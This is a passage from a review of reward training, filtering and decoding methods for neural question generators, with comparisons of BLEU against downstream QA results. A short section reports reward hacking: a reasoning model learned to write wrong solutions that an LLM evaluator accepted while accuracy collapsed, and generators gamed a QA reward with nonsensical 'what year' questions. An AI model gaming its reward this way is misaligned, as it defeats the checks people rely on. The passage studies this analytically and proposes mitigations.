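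When the generator was rewarded only for BLEU, the judges accepted 47.5% of its questions as grammatical and 41.5% as relevant. With the extra rewards, these figures rose to 82% and 78.3%. BLEU-4 rose only from 14.5 to 15.0, so the similarity metric captured little of the improvement the judges saw.

This is evidence against rejecting all QA rewards, but Kumar and colleagues always combined the QA reward with a reward for overlapping with the source sentence, so their results don't show how much the QA reward contributed. The overlap reward may explain much of the gain, because a generator that borrows phrases from a grammatical sentence will often produce a grammatical and relevant question. Their generators also had a lot of room to improve. For a passage about an earthquake, the one trained on BLEU wrote "how much did it making for the earthquake of the economic?"

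Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, tested three rewards on HotpotQA, separately and then together. Their fluency reward was negative perplexity. For relevance, they trained a classifier to distinguish human questions from damaged ones. They damaged a question by replacing it with one about another document, or by swapping one of its names for another from the same document or elsewhere.

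Their answerability reward depended on the highest probability that a QA model gave to any phrase in the document, whereas QAP is the probability of the intended answer. A question could therefore earn the reward by leading the model to a confident wrong answer.

Workers rated the questions that five generators wrote for 200 documents:

| Reward | BLEU-4 | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
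|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.46 | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 15.22 | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 14.83 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 13.95 | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 15.41 | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

The relevance reward improved all three ratings and cut the share of unreadable questions from 11.8% to 4.4%. The answerability reward lowered all three, answerability the most. All the rewards raised BLEU-4, but the generator with the highest BLEU-4 wrote fewer answerable questions than the one with the lowest. Part of the rise in BLEU-4 came from shorter questions. The untuned generator's questions averaged 1.44 times the length of the human ones, and training on all three rewards cut this to 1.13.

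Xie and colleagues traced the answerability problem to the generated questions. After training on the answerability reward, 45.0% of them were "what year" questions, up from 11.2%. HotpotQA contains many questions about dates, and the QA model had apparently learned that a "what year" question can usually be answered. It gave a high reward to a nonsensical question about a book, "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" A sensible question about which country two New York buildings are in got a low reward, probably because answering it takes some background knowledge. The median reward was low whether or not people could answer the question.

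All of HotpotQA's questions have answers, so a QA model trained on them isn't trained to recognize unanswerable questions. But the relevance classifier was trained on thousands of defective questions, with defects similar to those in the generator's output. For example, generators of this period often produced questions containing names that were not in the document, and the classifier had learned to detect such names.

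Xie and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether a reward agrees with human ratings before training on it. This advice is sensible, but it is based on three rewards, and such agreement does not guarantee that training will improve the questions. Hosking and Riedel's QA score agreed moderately well with their raters, but training on it together with fluency made the questions worse.

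Scialom and Staiano (2019), in *Ask to Learn*, tried to design a reward that would be harder to exploit. They wanted questions that a curious reader might ask about a sentence but that the sentence does not answer. Their reward was a QA model's confidence given the rest of the paragraph, minus its confidence given only the sentence. A question that raised the model's confidence equally for both would gain nothing. Three raters judged questions on 50 samples. Training with the reward raised relevance from 2.54 to 2.65 out of 5 but lowered soundness (whether the question made sense) from 3.21 to 3.09. Both differences are small for a sample of this size.

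### Choosing questions instead of training on the score

Hosking and Riedel suggested that a developer could instead leave the generator unchanged, have it write many questions for each answer, and use the same scores to rank them or discard the worst. This approach suits scores that identify bad questions better than they identify good ones.

Ranking also limits the damage a faulty score can do. If the generator samples ten questions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, no question can become more than ten times as likely as before. A fragment like "who in anglicans ?" would remain rare if the generator seldom wrote it before ranking. Reward training has no such limit and can turn a rare fragment into the usual output.

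Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting Better Samples from Pre-trained LLMs*, prompted a language model to select the best of several generated questions, without retraining the generator or using human reference questions. The selected questions were better than greedy output in both automatic and human evaluations. Zhang and Bansal discarded generated questions with a QAP below 0.4. This shrank the training set from 120,000 examples to 69,000 but raised the EM of a QA model trained on it from 54.6 to 62.0. A stricter cutoff of 0.8 left 40,000 examples and gave an EM of 57.5.

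A filter can also remove the wrong questions. R-Zero, a system from 2025, trains a question writer against a solver and keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, to find questions of medium difficulty. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge whether 200 questions from each of five training rounds were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was 27.6% among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter. Badly posed questions can also make a solver's answers disagree, so the filter probably kept many of them because they looked moderately hard.

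### Rewards for current models

A language model now often supplies the reward, and training can exploit its weaknesses too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model to solve reasoning problems by rewarding it for favorable judgments from an evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. Zhang and Bansal's mixed loss similarly tied training to human questions, which the generator could not manipulate.

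The "what year" problem has a modern parallel. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another model judging the answers. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, on questions that were not in its training set. The judge's mistakes about individual answers mostly did not spread to new questions. If question generators behave similarly, a reward model that consistently misjudges one type of question is more dangerous than one that makes the same number of scattered mistakes.

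Some developers train the reward model on human judgments. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask critical questions about research, found that leading language models predicted people's preferences poorly, so it trained its own reward model on human ratings instead.

Rewards for difficulty need a different safeguard because a generator can earn them by writing impossible questions, as Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask-E*. They reward a mathematics question only if a third model reaches the same answer in all three of its attempts and exactly one of two solvers matches that answer. The best question writer they tested met this condition in 44.9% of its attempts. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) gives higher rewards for harder questions, but gives none if a question is too similar to recent ones or if the solver almost never succeeds, since the supplied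 answer may then be wrong.

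## Do higher-scoring generators produce better training data?

Human raters can judge whether a question is clear, but not how much a QA model will learn from it. Training a QA model on the questions and then testing it measures this directly. In the few experiments that have done so, generators with much higher scores have mostly produced better training data. Small differences in score have been a poor guide to which generator's data is better, and reward training usually changes the score only slightly.

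### A test in four steps

Zhang and Bansal wanted to know how well a generator could replace the people who write training questions. Their QA-based evaluation works as follows:

1. Take passages that have no human-written questions, with an answer already marked in each.
2. Have the generator write a question for each passage and answer.
3. Train a QA model on these questions and answers.
4. Test the QA model on human-written SQuAD questions. Its EM and F1 are the generator's result.

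The passages and answers came from a collection that Xinya Du and Claire Cardie made from Wikipedia in 2018. It has roughly a million answers, about 12 times as many as SQuAD's training set, and Zhang and Bansal used only part of it. They split SQuAD's public development set of 10,570 questions in half, using one half to make choices during development and the other for final results.

All the generators write questions for the same passages and answers, so a difference between the QA models should come from the questions. The test needs no reference questions for the new passages, so a generator isn't penalized for wording a good question differently from a crowdworker. Questions that don't fit their answers are wrong training examples, and enough of them should lower the QA model's EM.

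*ExpertGenQA* (2025), which generates questions to train document-search models, says this kind of test needs too much computing power for regular use during development. The result also depends on the QA model and the test questions, so it doesn't measure the quality of the generated questions alone.

### Higher scores, nearly the same QA results

The main comparison was between two versions of one generator. Both used ELMo, a language model from 2018 that represents each word according to the sentence around it. One version had only ordinary training. The other then trained on QPP and QAP, the rewards for paraphrasing the human question and for leading a QA model to the intended answer. Reward training raised all three of these scores:

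| Score | Ordinary training | With QPP and QAP rewards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 17.00 | 18.37 | +1.37 |
| Q-BLEU-1 | 47.80 | 49.63 | +1.83 |
| QAP | 45.15 | 48.37 | +3.22 |

The rise in QAP is the least informative because QAP was one of the rewards. BLEU-4 and Q-BLEU-1 also rose, although neither was used as a reward, which shows that the wording of the questions also became closer to that of the human ones.

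Zhang and Bansal then trained QA models on three amounts of data from each generator. The rewarded generator's questions raised both EM and F1 by about 0.4 on average, but the results differed across the three amounts. EM rose by 0.83 and F1 by 0.43 with one amount, EM rose by 0.46 and F1 fell by 0.04 with another, and EM fell by 0.09 and F1 rose by 0.78 with the third.

These results come from the test half, which has roughly 5,300 questions. The largest EM gain is therefore about 44 more correct answers, the next is about 24, and the loss is about 5. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Suppose that on 15% of the test questions, one QA model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in EM, which is the typical size of a chance difference, would be

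$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{5300}} \approx 0.0053$$

or about half a point. A difference of up to one point in either direction would then be unremarkable, even if the two sets of questions were equally useful. The 15% is only an assumption, but 10% or 20% would lead to much the same conclusion.

This calculation accounts only for the choice of test questions. Training the same QA model twice on the same data also gives slightly different results, because training involves random choices. The paper and its appendix report no repeated QA runs, so the size of that variation is unknown. Comparing the generators at three amounts of data partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs, but every QA model was tested on the same questions, so a set that happened to favor the rewarded generator could have helped it more than once.

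Zhang and Bansal describe their method as the best on QA-based evaluation. It scored higher on average, but the ordinary generator scored slightly higher in two of the six comparisons. The results fit either a real gain of around half a point or no gain at all, and are hard to reconcile with a large gain.

They also compared the generators after adding SQuAD's own training questions to the synthetic ones. This is closer to how a developer would use the questions, but it makes differences between the generators harder to detect because both QA models also learn from the same human-written questions.

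People preferred the rewarded generator's questions by 160 to 131, but this result is just as inconclusive. Excluding ties, the rewarded generator's share was 55% (95% confidence interval about 49% to 61%). If the true share is 55%, an experiment would need around 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

### Why a BLEU point is not worth an EM point

The gains of 1.37 in BLEU and 0.4 in EM are in different units, so the smaller EM figure doesn't show that the improvement shrank. An EM point is one more correct answer in every hundred. BLEU is based on a geometric mean of word-sequence matches, and a one-point rise doesn't correspond to any fixed number of better questions.

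When Nema and Khapra damaged SQuAD questions in different ways, the drop in the QA model's F1 for each BLEU point lost varied almost fivefold. It was about 0.08 points when they removed function words, 0.32 when they removed content words other than names, and 0.38 when they changed the question word.

Each gain could also be measured as a share of the gap between generated and human questions. BLEU has no usable score to represent human quality. A generator would reach 100 only by reproducing one crowdworker's exact questions, and the new human questions that Nguyen and colleagues collected averaged 12.8. If 12.8 is taken as the human score, the ordinary generator could seem better than people before any reward training, although its score comes from a different sample. For QA performance, the natural comparison is the result of training on human questions for the same passages and answers,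 but nobody had written human questions for the passages in Du and Cardie's collection.

The remaining option is to compare a gain with the differences between other generators. A gain of 0.4 EM points is disappointing if generators 1.4 BLEU points apart usually differ by two EM points as sources of training data, but it is about what one should expect if they usually differ by very little.

### Larger improvements did carry over

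Zhang and Bansal included an older generator by Du and Cardie in their comparison. It had a lower BLEU score than either ELMo version, and QA models trained on its questions were clearly worse. A developer could have used BLEU to choose correctly between the old generator and a new one, but it was much less useful for deciding whether reward training had improved the new generator.

Better generators later produced much better training data. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) fine-tuned a QA model with 345 million parameters entirely on generated questions, and it did better on SQuAD than the same model trained on SQuAD's human questions. The passages could also be synthetic, written by a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters. Training on the human questions afterwards improved the result further. But performance also rose roughly with the logarithm of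 the amount of text, until it began to level off at around 100 megabytes, so the result does not isolate the effect of question quality.

Reward training also improved Zhang and Bansal's results when they replaced ELMo with BERT, another language model from 2018. A QA model trained on the BERT-based generator's questions had an EM of 58.63 before the generator's reward training. All three combinations of rewards improved on this, with EMs from 59.11 to 60.49, or gains of 0.48 to 1.86 points. The largest gain is about 98 more correct answers on half of the development set. Under the same 15% assumption as before, the largest gain is well beyond what the choice of test questions would explain, but the smallest is not.

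This is the paper's best evidence that reward training can make questions more useful. It is also evidence against using BLEU to choose the reward, because the generator with the highest BLEU in this experiment did not produce the questions that trained the best QA model. However, the order of the three rewarded generators is uncertain because there were no repeated runs.

The BERT results should not be compared directly with the ELMo results, because the ELMo results are from the test half and the paper does not specify which half it used for BERT. If it was the development half, the BERT scores may be slightly too high, because researchers use that half to make choices about their systems. The experiment with a QAP filter used the development half, and the filter raised EM far more than rewards did in any of these comparisons.

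### Five generators in almost the same order

In *Generative Language Models for Paragraph-Level Question Generation*, Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2022) ran the same kind of test on newer generators. They fine-tuned three sizes of T5 and two sizes of BART, both general-purpose language models, to write SQuAD questions. Each generator then wrote questions for all of the roughly one million answers in Du and Cardie's collection, because the choice of a subset might have affected the results. Ushio and colleagues trained a BERT QA model on each set of questions, with no human-written questions added, and tested it on all 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set.

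| Generator | Parameters (millions) | BLEU-4 | QA model's F1 | QA model's EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 770 | 27.21 | 70.86 | 59.04 |
| BART-large | 400 | 26.17 | 70.40 | 58.60 |
| T5-base | 220 | 26.13 | 70.33 | 58.14 |
| BART-base | 140 | 24.68 | 70.10 | 58.46 |
| T5-small | 60 | 24.40 | 68.90 | 56.96 |

BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR all rank the five generators in the same order as F1. EM differs only in placing BART-base above T5-base, by about 34 questions. This agreement appears to support the similarity metrics, since five items would fall into a particular order by chance only once in 120 times.

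The sizes of the BLEU differences, however, don't match the sizes of the QA gains. BART-base scored only 0.28 BLEU points above T5-small, but the QA model trained on its questions had an F1 1.20 points higher. T5-base scored 1.45 BLEU points above BART-base, but F1 rose by only 0.23 and EM fell by 0.32. Zhang and Bansal's two ELMo generators are about as far apart on BLEU as T5-base and BART-base, so their average gain of 0.4 looks ordinary for that difference.

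Most of the agreement between the rankings comes from T5-small, whose questions were clearly the least useful. The other four generators span 2.53 BLEU points but only 0.76 F1 points. BART-large and T5-base, for instance, are 0.07 F1 points apart, so a second run could easily reverse their order.

A simpler explanation for the matching order is that larger models are better at both scoring well and producing useful data. Parameter count ranks the generators exactly as BLEU does, so model size alone would have predicted the F1 ranking. Ushio and colleagues also describe QA accuracy as correlating with generator size. Their experiment shows that more capable generators tend to do better on both measures, but a developer who trains one generator to score higher needs to know whether the higher score makes that same generator more useful.

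Ushio and colleagues tried 24 combinations of training settings for each model and kept the one with the highest BLEU on held-out questions. Without this search, BART-large scored 2.22 points lower, which would put it at 23.95, below T5-small. Comparing training data from the untuned BART-large and T5-small would show whether model size or BLEU better predicted the data's usefulness in this case, but the QA experiment included only the tuned versions.

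Ushio and colleagues also had five people rate each of 3,000 generated questions from 1 to 3, partly on whether the intended answer was correct for the question. T5-large averaged 2.80 on this quality, BART-large 2.70 and T5-small 2.51, in line with the QA results. A version of T5-large that saw only the sentence containing the answer, instead of the whole paragraph, had a higher BLEU score than T5-small on the rated questions (14.88 against 13.43) but a slightly lower rating (2.47 against 2.51).

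One of its questions suggests why. The passage was about recordings of Chopin, and the answer was the date of an 1895 performance of one of his nocturnes. The generator wasn't given the rest of the paragraph, and it asked, "When was the earliest recording of Beethoven's Nocturne in E major?" Raters gave the question full marks for grammar and clarity but the lowest mark for fitting the answer. Naming the wrong composer changes one word, so it lowers a similarity score only slightly.

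### A reward that reported larger gains

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *QRelScore*, report a much larger improvement in QA from training with a new reward. Their metric, also called QRelScore, measures how relevant a question is to its passage without using a reference question. One of its two parts uses BERT's representations to match each word in the question with the most closely related word in the passage. This part alone can miss a serious error. For a passage about Jack driving to a bazaar to buy milk and honey, "Where did Jack buy his car?" scored 0.816, not far below the 0.905 for a valid question about the milk and honey.

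The other part measures whether reading the question first makes the passage easier for the language model GPT-2 to predict:

$$G = \max\left(\frac{\log p(\text{passage} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{passage})}{|\log p(\text{passage})|},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose the log probability of a passage is −200 on its own and −180 after the question. Then G is 20/200, or 0.1. An irrelevant question should raise the passage's probability little or not at all, so its G should be near 0. Wang and colleagues rescale both parts and combine them with a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low.

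On SQuAD questions, QRelScore had a correlation of 0.513 with human ratings of answerability, compared with 0.472 for BARTScore, the closest competitor, and 0.198 for BLEU-4. BARTScore is based on the probability that a BART model gives to a text.

To test QRelScore as a reward, Wang and colleagues trained a BART generator with Zhang and Bansal's method, which compares sampled questions with greedy ones. The trained generator then wrote eight candidate questions for each answer in the paragraphs of SQuAD's training set. Wang and colleagues kept all the candidates except those that were very short or very long or contained the answer. They drew 90,000 of the remaining questions at random and added them to SQuAD's human-written questions to train a small QA model.

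The QA model improved steadily as Wang and colleagues added generated questions. When they had added as many questions as the original training set contained, EM was up by 4.36% and F1 by 3.13%. They say this demonstrates QRelScore's value as a reward.

The comparison does not show that higher-scoring generators produce better training data, because it does not include a generator without reward training. The reported gain is the difference between adding generated questions and adding none. An ordinary BART generator could also have written eight questions for each answer, and a QA model might have gained just as much from them. Measuring the effect of the reward would require a third QA model, trained on the same number of questions from the ordinary generator after the same filtering.

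The only other generator in the experiment was trained with BARTScore as its reward. The generator trained with QRelScore produced better training data, both with all of SQuAD's human questions and with a quarter of them. This suggests that the choice of reward matters, and the better result came from the reward that agreed more with human ratings. But the experiment compared only two rewards, and both could have been better or worse than no reward at all. Reward training may do harm, since people rated Hosking and Riedel's generator lower after it.

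The missing comparison matters here because Wang and colleagues calculate the reward from the question and the passage alone, without the intended answer. "What forms as smaller droplets coalesce?" is highly relevant to the passage on precipitation and could earn a high reward even when the intended answer is "gravity". Only the ordinary next-word loss, which they kept at full weight throughout, trains the generator to fit its question to the answer. If reward training weakened that fit, the questions would be more relevant but more of them would have wrong answers, and the experiment could not detect this.

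### When the lower-scoring generator wins

In all these comparisons, the generator with the lowest BLEU was also the least useful, or close to it. *QAmeleon* (2022) reports a clear exception. The QAmeleon system produces QA training data in many languages from only five human-written examples per language. Its developers compared it with mT5-XL, a multilingual version of T5, which they fine-tuned on the same small number of examples to write questions. They trained a separate QA model on each system's questions and tested it on TyDiQA-GoldP, a multilingual set of human-written questions.

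The mT5-XL questions had a slightly higher average BLEU, but the QAmeleon questions trained a much better QA model. The developers conclude that BLEU does not correlate with downstream performance. Two generators are too few to establish that, and the results from Ushio and colleagues' five generators suggest the opposite. But this case does show that choosing the generator with the higher BLEU can produce far worse training data.

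## Can lower-scoring but more varied questions train a better model?

The same generator can produce different questions depending on how a program picks words from its probabilities. Searching for the most probable question usually gives a closer match to human wording, while picking words partly at random gives more varied questions and a lower BLEU score. Sultan, Chandel and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Importance of Diversity in Question Generation for QA* that partly random picking produced better training data for seven of their eight generators. In other experiments, the gain has ranged from almost none to larger than theirs.

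### Beam search and nucleus sampling

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word at each step, does not always produce a generator's most probable question. Suppose a generator has the master-of-arts passage and the answer "1854", and gives the first word "When" a probability of 0.55 and "In" a probability of 0.25 (these numbers are invented). Greedy decoding picks "When". If "did" and "was" each have a probability of 0.4 after "When", then "When did" and "When was" each have a probability of 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. If "what" has a probability of 0.98 after "In", then "In what" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245, which is higher than either.

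Beam search keeps several unfinished questions at once. With a beam of five, the program extends each of the five by every possible next word, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats. It then returns the finished question with the highest probability, usually adjusted for length. The same passage and answer always give the same question.

Nucleus sampling picks each word at random, but only from a short list called the nucleus. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, defined the nucleus N as the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number p. The program rescales those probabilities so that they add up to 1:

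$$P_N(w) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(w)}{\sum_{v \in N} P(v)} & \text{if } w \in N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If p is 0.95, the nucleus in the example is "When", "In" and "What", with probabilities of 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17. If p is 0.5, it contains only "When".

Each word outside the nucleus is improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them. If together they hold 5% of the probability at every step, a twelve-word question sampled from the whole vocabulary has a 46% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2's whole vocabulary, the output was incoherent. When they used beam search, the model kept repeating the name of a Mexican university.

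They considered beam search less of a problem in tasks like translation, where the input largely determines the output. Question generation falls in between, since the passage and answer limit the question but still leave a choice of facts and wording. For a passage about Nikola Tesla's 75th birthday, one of Sultan and colleagues' generators produced a question about who appeared on the cover of *Time* and another about which "mad scientist" received congratulations from more than 70 people. Both have the same answer but use different facts, and the passage never describes Tesla as a mad scientist.

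### Why a single reference favors the likeliest question

Suppose people choose the first word of a question in the proportions above. A generator that always writes "When" matches the human question's first word 55% of the time. One that uses nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 matches it only about 41% of the time (0.57 × 0.55 + 0.26 × 0.25 + 0.17 × 0.16). The second generator imitates people better, because it uses each opening about as often as they do, but it scores lower, even if all of its questions are correct.

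Schlichtkrull and Cheng (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating for Diversity in Question Generation over Text* that adding more reference questions doesn't fully solve the problem. Given the sentence "Germany won the 2014 world cup", one person might ask who won and another which event Germany won. A generator that always produces the first question gets a perfect score on the usual metrics, even though it never produces the second.

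Schlichtkrull and Cheng scored sets of generated questions on precision, the average match between each generated question and its closest reference, and recall, the average match between each reference and its closest generated question. If only exact matches count, a generator that repeats correct questions but covers only half of the references has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. They also built a more varied generator and had people rate its diversity from 1 to 3. The rating rose from 1.11 to 1.78 with no loss of fluency or relevance, while ordinary METEOR rose only from 15.98 to 16.34. They did not train a QA model on the questions.

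### Lower BLEU and better training data

Sultan and colleagues tested this. They made eight question generators by fine-tuning two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 5%, 20%, 50% or 100% of about 76,000 SQuAD questions. For every answer in the development set, each generator wrote one question using beam search and another at each of four values of p using nucleus sampling. The researchers trained a BERT QA model on each set of generated questions and tested it on about 12,000 human-written ones.

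These results are for the larger generator with all the training questions, averaged over five runs. BLEU-1 is the version of BLEU that counts only single words.

| How the generator picked words | BLEU-1 | METEOR | QA model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, beam of 5 | 41.6 | 46.7 | 84.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.1 | 40.6 | 46.1 | 84.9 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.5 | 40.3 | 45.7 | 85.0 |
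| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.75 | 38.8 | 43.7 | 85.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 34.4 | 38.3 | 86.1 |

The two similarity metrics rank the settings in the reverse order of F1. Human-written questions for the same answers gave an F1 of 86.3. Changing how the generator picked words therefore closed most of the gap between beam search and human questions, without further training of the generator. Chance is also a less likely explanation here than for Zhang and Bansal's small gains from reward training, because this experiment used five runs and a larger test set.

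Randomness explains only part of the 1.6-point gain in F1. At p = 0.1, the nucleus almost always contained a single word, so the output was practically greedy, yet F1 was 0.4 points higher than with beam search. The remaining 1.2 points came from widening the nucleus. The generator wrote only one question per answer, so the variety was across the training set, where different passages received different kinds of questions. Writing five questions per answer raised F1 only a little further, to 86.4.

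With very little training data for the generator, the benefit mostly disappeared:

| Share of training questions | Smaller generator, beam search | Smaller generator, p = 0.95 | Larger generator, beam search | Larger generator, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| 20% | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| 50% | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 86.1 |

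A generator trained on only 3,800 questions likely gives wrong words more probability, so sampling adds more mistakes along with variety. With 20% of the data or more, sampling was always better than beam search. The larger generator did better with sampling and 20% of the data (85.3) than with beam search and all of the data (84.5).

When all eight generators use nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, BLEU-1 ranks them in the same order as F1, apart from one tie in F1. This agrees with the results for T5 and BART, where more capable generators did better on both measures. But BLEU-1 is misleading for choosing between ways of picking words, because wider sampling lowers the score while making the questions more useful as training data.

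Sultan and colleagues also tried four of the generators on NewsQA, a dataset about CNN articles, without training them on any news questions. For the larger generator trained on all the SQuAD data, F1 rose from 60.6 with beam search to 63.8 with p = 0.95, even though sampling should be riskier on unfamiliar text. ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, fell from 39.1 to 33.4. For the larger generator trained on 20% of the data, F1 rose by only 0.2. NewsQA's own human-written questions gave an F1 of 67.9.

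### A score that gives credit for variety

Sultan and colleagues proposed a score that combines accuracy and diversity:

$$\text{Score} = w \cdot P(\text{GT}) + (1 - w) \cdot P(\text{GT} \in N)$$

GT, for ground truth, is the next word of the human question. The generator reads the question up to that word and assigns probabilities to what comes next. P(GT) is the average probability that sampling from the nucleus picks the human's word. P(GT ∈ N) is how often the nucleus contains that word. It is used to measure diversity because a wider nucleus includes the human's word more often. The weight w sets the importance of accuracy relative to diversity.

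In the first-word example, a nucleus at p = 0.5 contains only "When", so accuracy and diversity are both 0.55, and the score is 0.55 at any weight. At p = 0.95, accuracy is 0.41 and diversity is 0.96. The wider nucleus therefore scores higher when w, the weight on accuracy, is 0.7 (0.57 to 0.55), but lower when w is 0.8 (0.52 to 0.55).

Sultan and colleagues used 0.7 for SQuAD and 0.8 for NewsQA. They drew many random groups of generators and settings and checked whether the score ranked the members of each group in the same order as F1. The median rank correlation was above 0.9 for every group size, while the best ROUGE score correlated poorly with F1, and sometimes negatively.

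They report that the score beats existing metrics over a wide range of values for the weight w, so the result does not depend on one value. But they describe no separate set of generators for tuning w. The random groups also overlap heavily, since all the SQuAD groups come from the same 32 combinations of generator and p. The high correlation therefore shows that the formula can fit these results, and a test on new generators would show whether it also predicts new ones.

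Another weakness of the diversity term is that it always equals 1 at p = 1, even for a generator that writes nonsense, because the nucleus is the whole vocabulary. Only the accuracy term could then lower the score.

### More variety with many more wrong answers

In *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020) tested a much larger increase in variety. They reran Zhang and Bansal's generator with both rewards, which they called SemQG, and compared it with their own generator, VQAG. VQAG picks an answer from the passage and then writes a question for it. Separate sets of random numbers influence the two steps, so drawing new numbers can produce a new question-answer pair.

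Generators of this kind often learn to ignore the random numbers. Shinoda and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty for each set of random numbers:

$$\text{penalty} = \left| D_{KL} - C \right|$$

D_KL measures how much the random numbers depend on the answer or question during training, and C is its target value. With C at 0, the 50 questions VQAG generated for the same answer were nearly identical. Their self-BLEU, which measures how similar each question is to the others, was 97.6. Raising C for questions to 20 cut self-BLEU to 44.4, compared with 91.4 for SemQG.

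SemQG matched the human questions much better, scoring 62.3 on a recall version of BLEU-1, compared with 48.2 for VQAG at that setting. Its questions were also more accurate, with human judges marking the answer correct for 75.4% of them, wrong for 2.8%, and partly correct for the rest. For VQAG with both targets at 20, the judges marked the answer correct for 42.9% of questions and wrong for 30.5%.

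Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT QA models on each set of generated questions and then on SQuAD's human-written ones. They tested the models on SQuAD and on 12 challenge sets, which include news questions, paraphrases, typing errors and passages with misleading sentences.

| | SemQG | VQAG |
|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | 1,204,000 | 432,000 |
| F1 on SQuAD (83.5 without generated questions) | 84.7 | 84.5 |
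| Challenge sets with the higher F1, one QA model | 5 | 7 |
| Challenge sets with the higher F1, three QA models averaged | 8 | 3 |

The last row adds up to 11 because one set was a tie. That row is probably more reliable, since averaging the predictions of three models reduces the effect of luck in any one training run.

VQAG's largest win with a single model was on a set of paraphrased questions designed to mislead, where it scored 59.0 to SemQG's 51.8. That set has only 56 questions, so the gap amounts to about four answers. VQAG's average F1 is 0.4 points higher than SemQG's across all 12 sets, but 0.2 points lower when that set is excluded.

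The comparison also does not isolate the effect of variety. VQAG supplied about a third as many questions, which makes its nearly equal SQuAD score more impressive. But its questions were based on SQuAD's training passages, while SemQG's were based on new Wikipedia articles, and the two systems used different answers. VQAG's data also combined three settings, and the one judges found 42.9% correct supplied only 68,000 of the 432,000 questions. Shinoda and colleagues still put the share of incorrect answers at about 30% in general.

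The experiment shows that a QA model can benefit from data with many wrong answers, at least if it trains on human-written questions afterwards. It is weaker evidence that variety makes up for those errors. InfoHCVAE, another generator that uses random numbers, has an extra training term to keep each question consistent with its answer. It generated questions from the same passages as VQAG, and a single QA model trained on its questions had a higher F1 on 9 of the 12 challenge sets than one trained on VQAG's. This fits the idea that varied questions are more useful when their answers are right, but InfoHCVAE also supplied almost twice as many questions, and the judges did not rate its questions.

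### Experiments that found little benefit

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) compared 13 ways of picking words, using the same BART generator, the same human-chosen answers and 87,598 questions each time. Nucleus sampling with p at 0.75 gave the best F1 on SQuAD, 83.2, but beam search with a beam of five reached 83.0. They concluded that the method made very little difference and chose beam search because it was about twice as efficient on their hardware.

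Bartolo and colleagues' results give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. Beam search with a beam of one is greedy, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.1 should be close to greedy, so the two should produce almost equally useful questions. But the resulting F1 scores differ by 0.9 points on SQuAD and by 0.7 to 1.5 on three sets of questions that people wrote to fool QA models. An advantage of about a point could easily go unnoticed in this experiment. Bartolo and colleagues also stopped at p = 0.75, while Sultan and colleagues had their best results at 0.95. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, though Sultan and colleagues did measure a full point of gain at 0.75 with their strongest generator.

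Zhang and Bansal tried diverse beam search, which penalizes candidate questions for being too similar. They added several generated questions per answer to SQuAD's human-written ones and trained a QA model on the mixture. F1 was 83.30 with diverse beam search and 83.23 with ordinary beam search, and exact match (EM) was 74.44 with both.

This is weak evidence against variety, because diverse beam search may not have produced much of it. SemQG's self-BLEU of 91.4 comes from the same generator with diverse beam search. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness on ordinary web text, where diverse beam search gave the least varied output of the methods compared.

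The human questions in the mixture may also have hidden a difference. In *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, Shakeri, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2020) generated five question-answer pairs per passage for Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. They compared beam search with nucleus sampling limited to the 20 most likely words. With generated data alone, sampling raised F1 from 63.19 to 66.19. When they added SQuAD's human questions, the F1 gain shrank to 0.39 and EM fell slightly.

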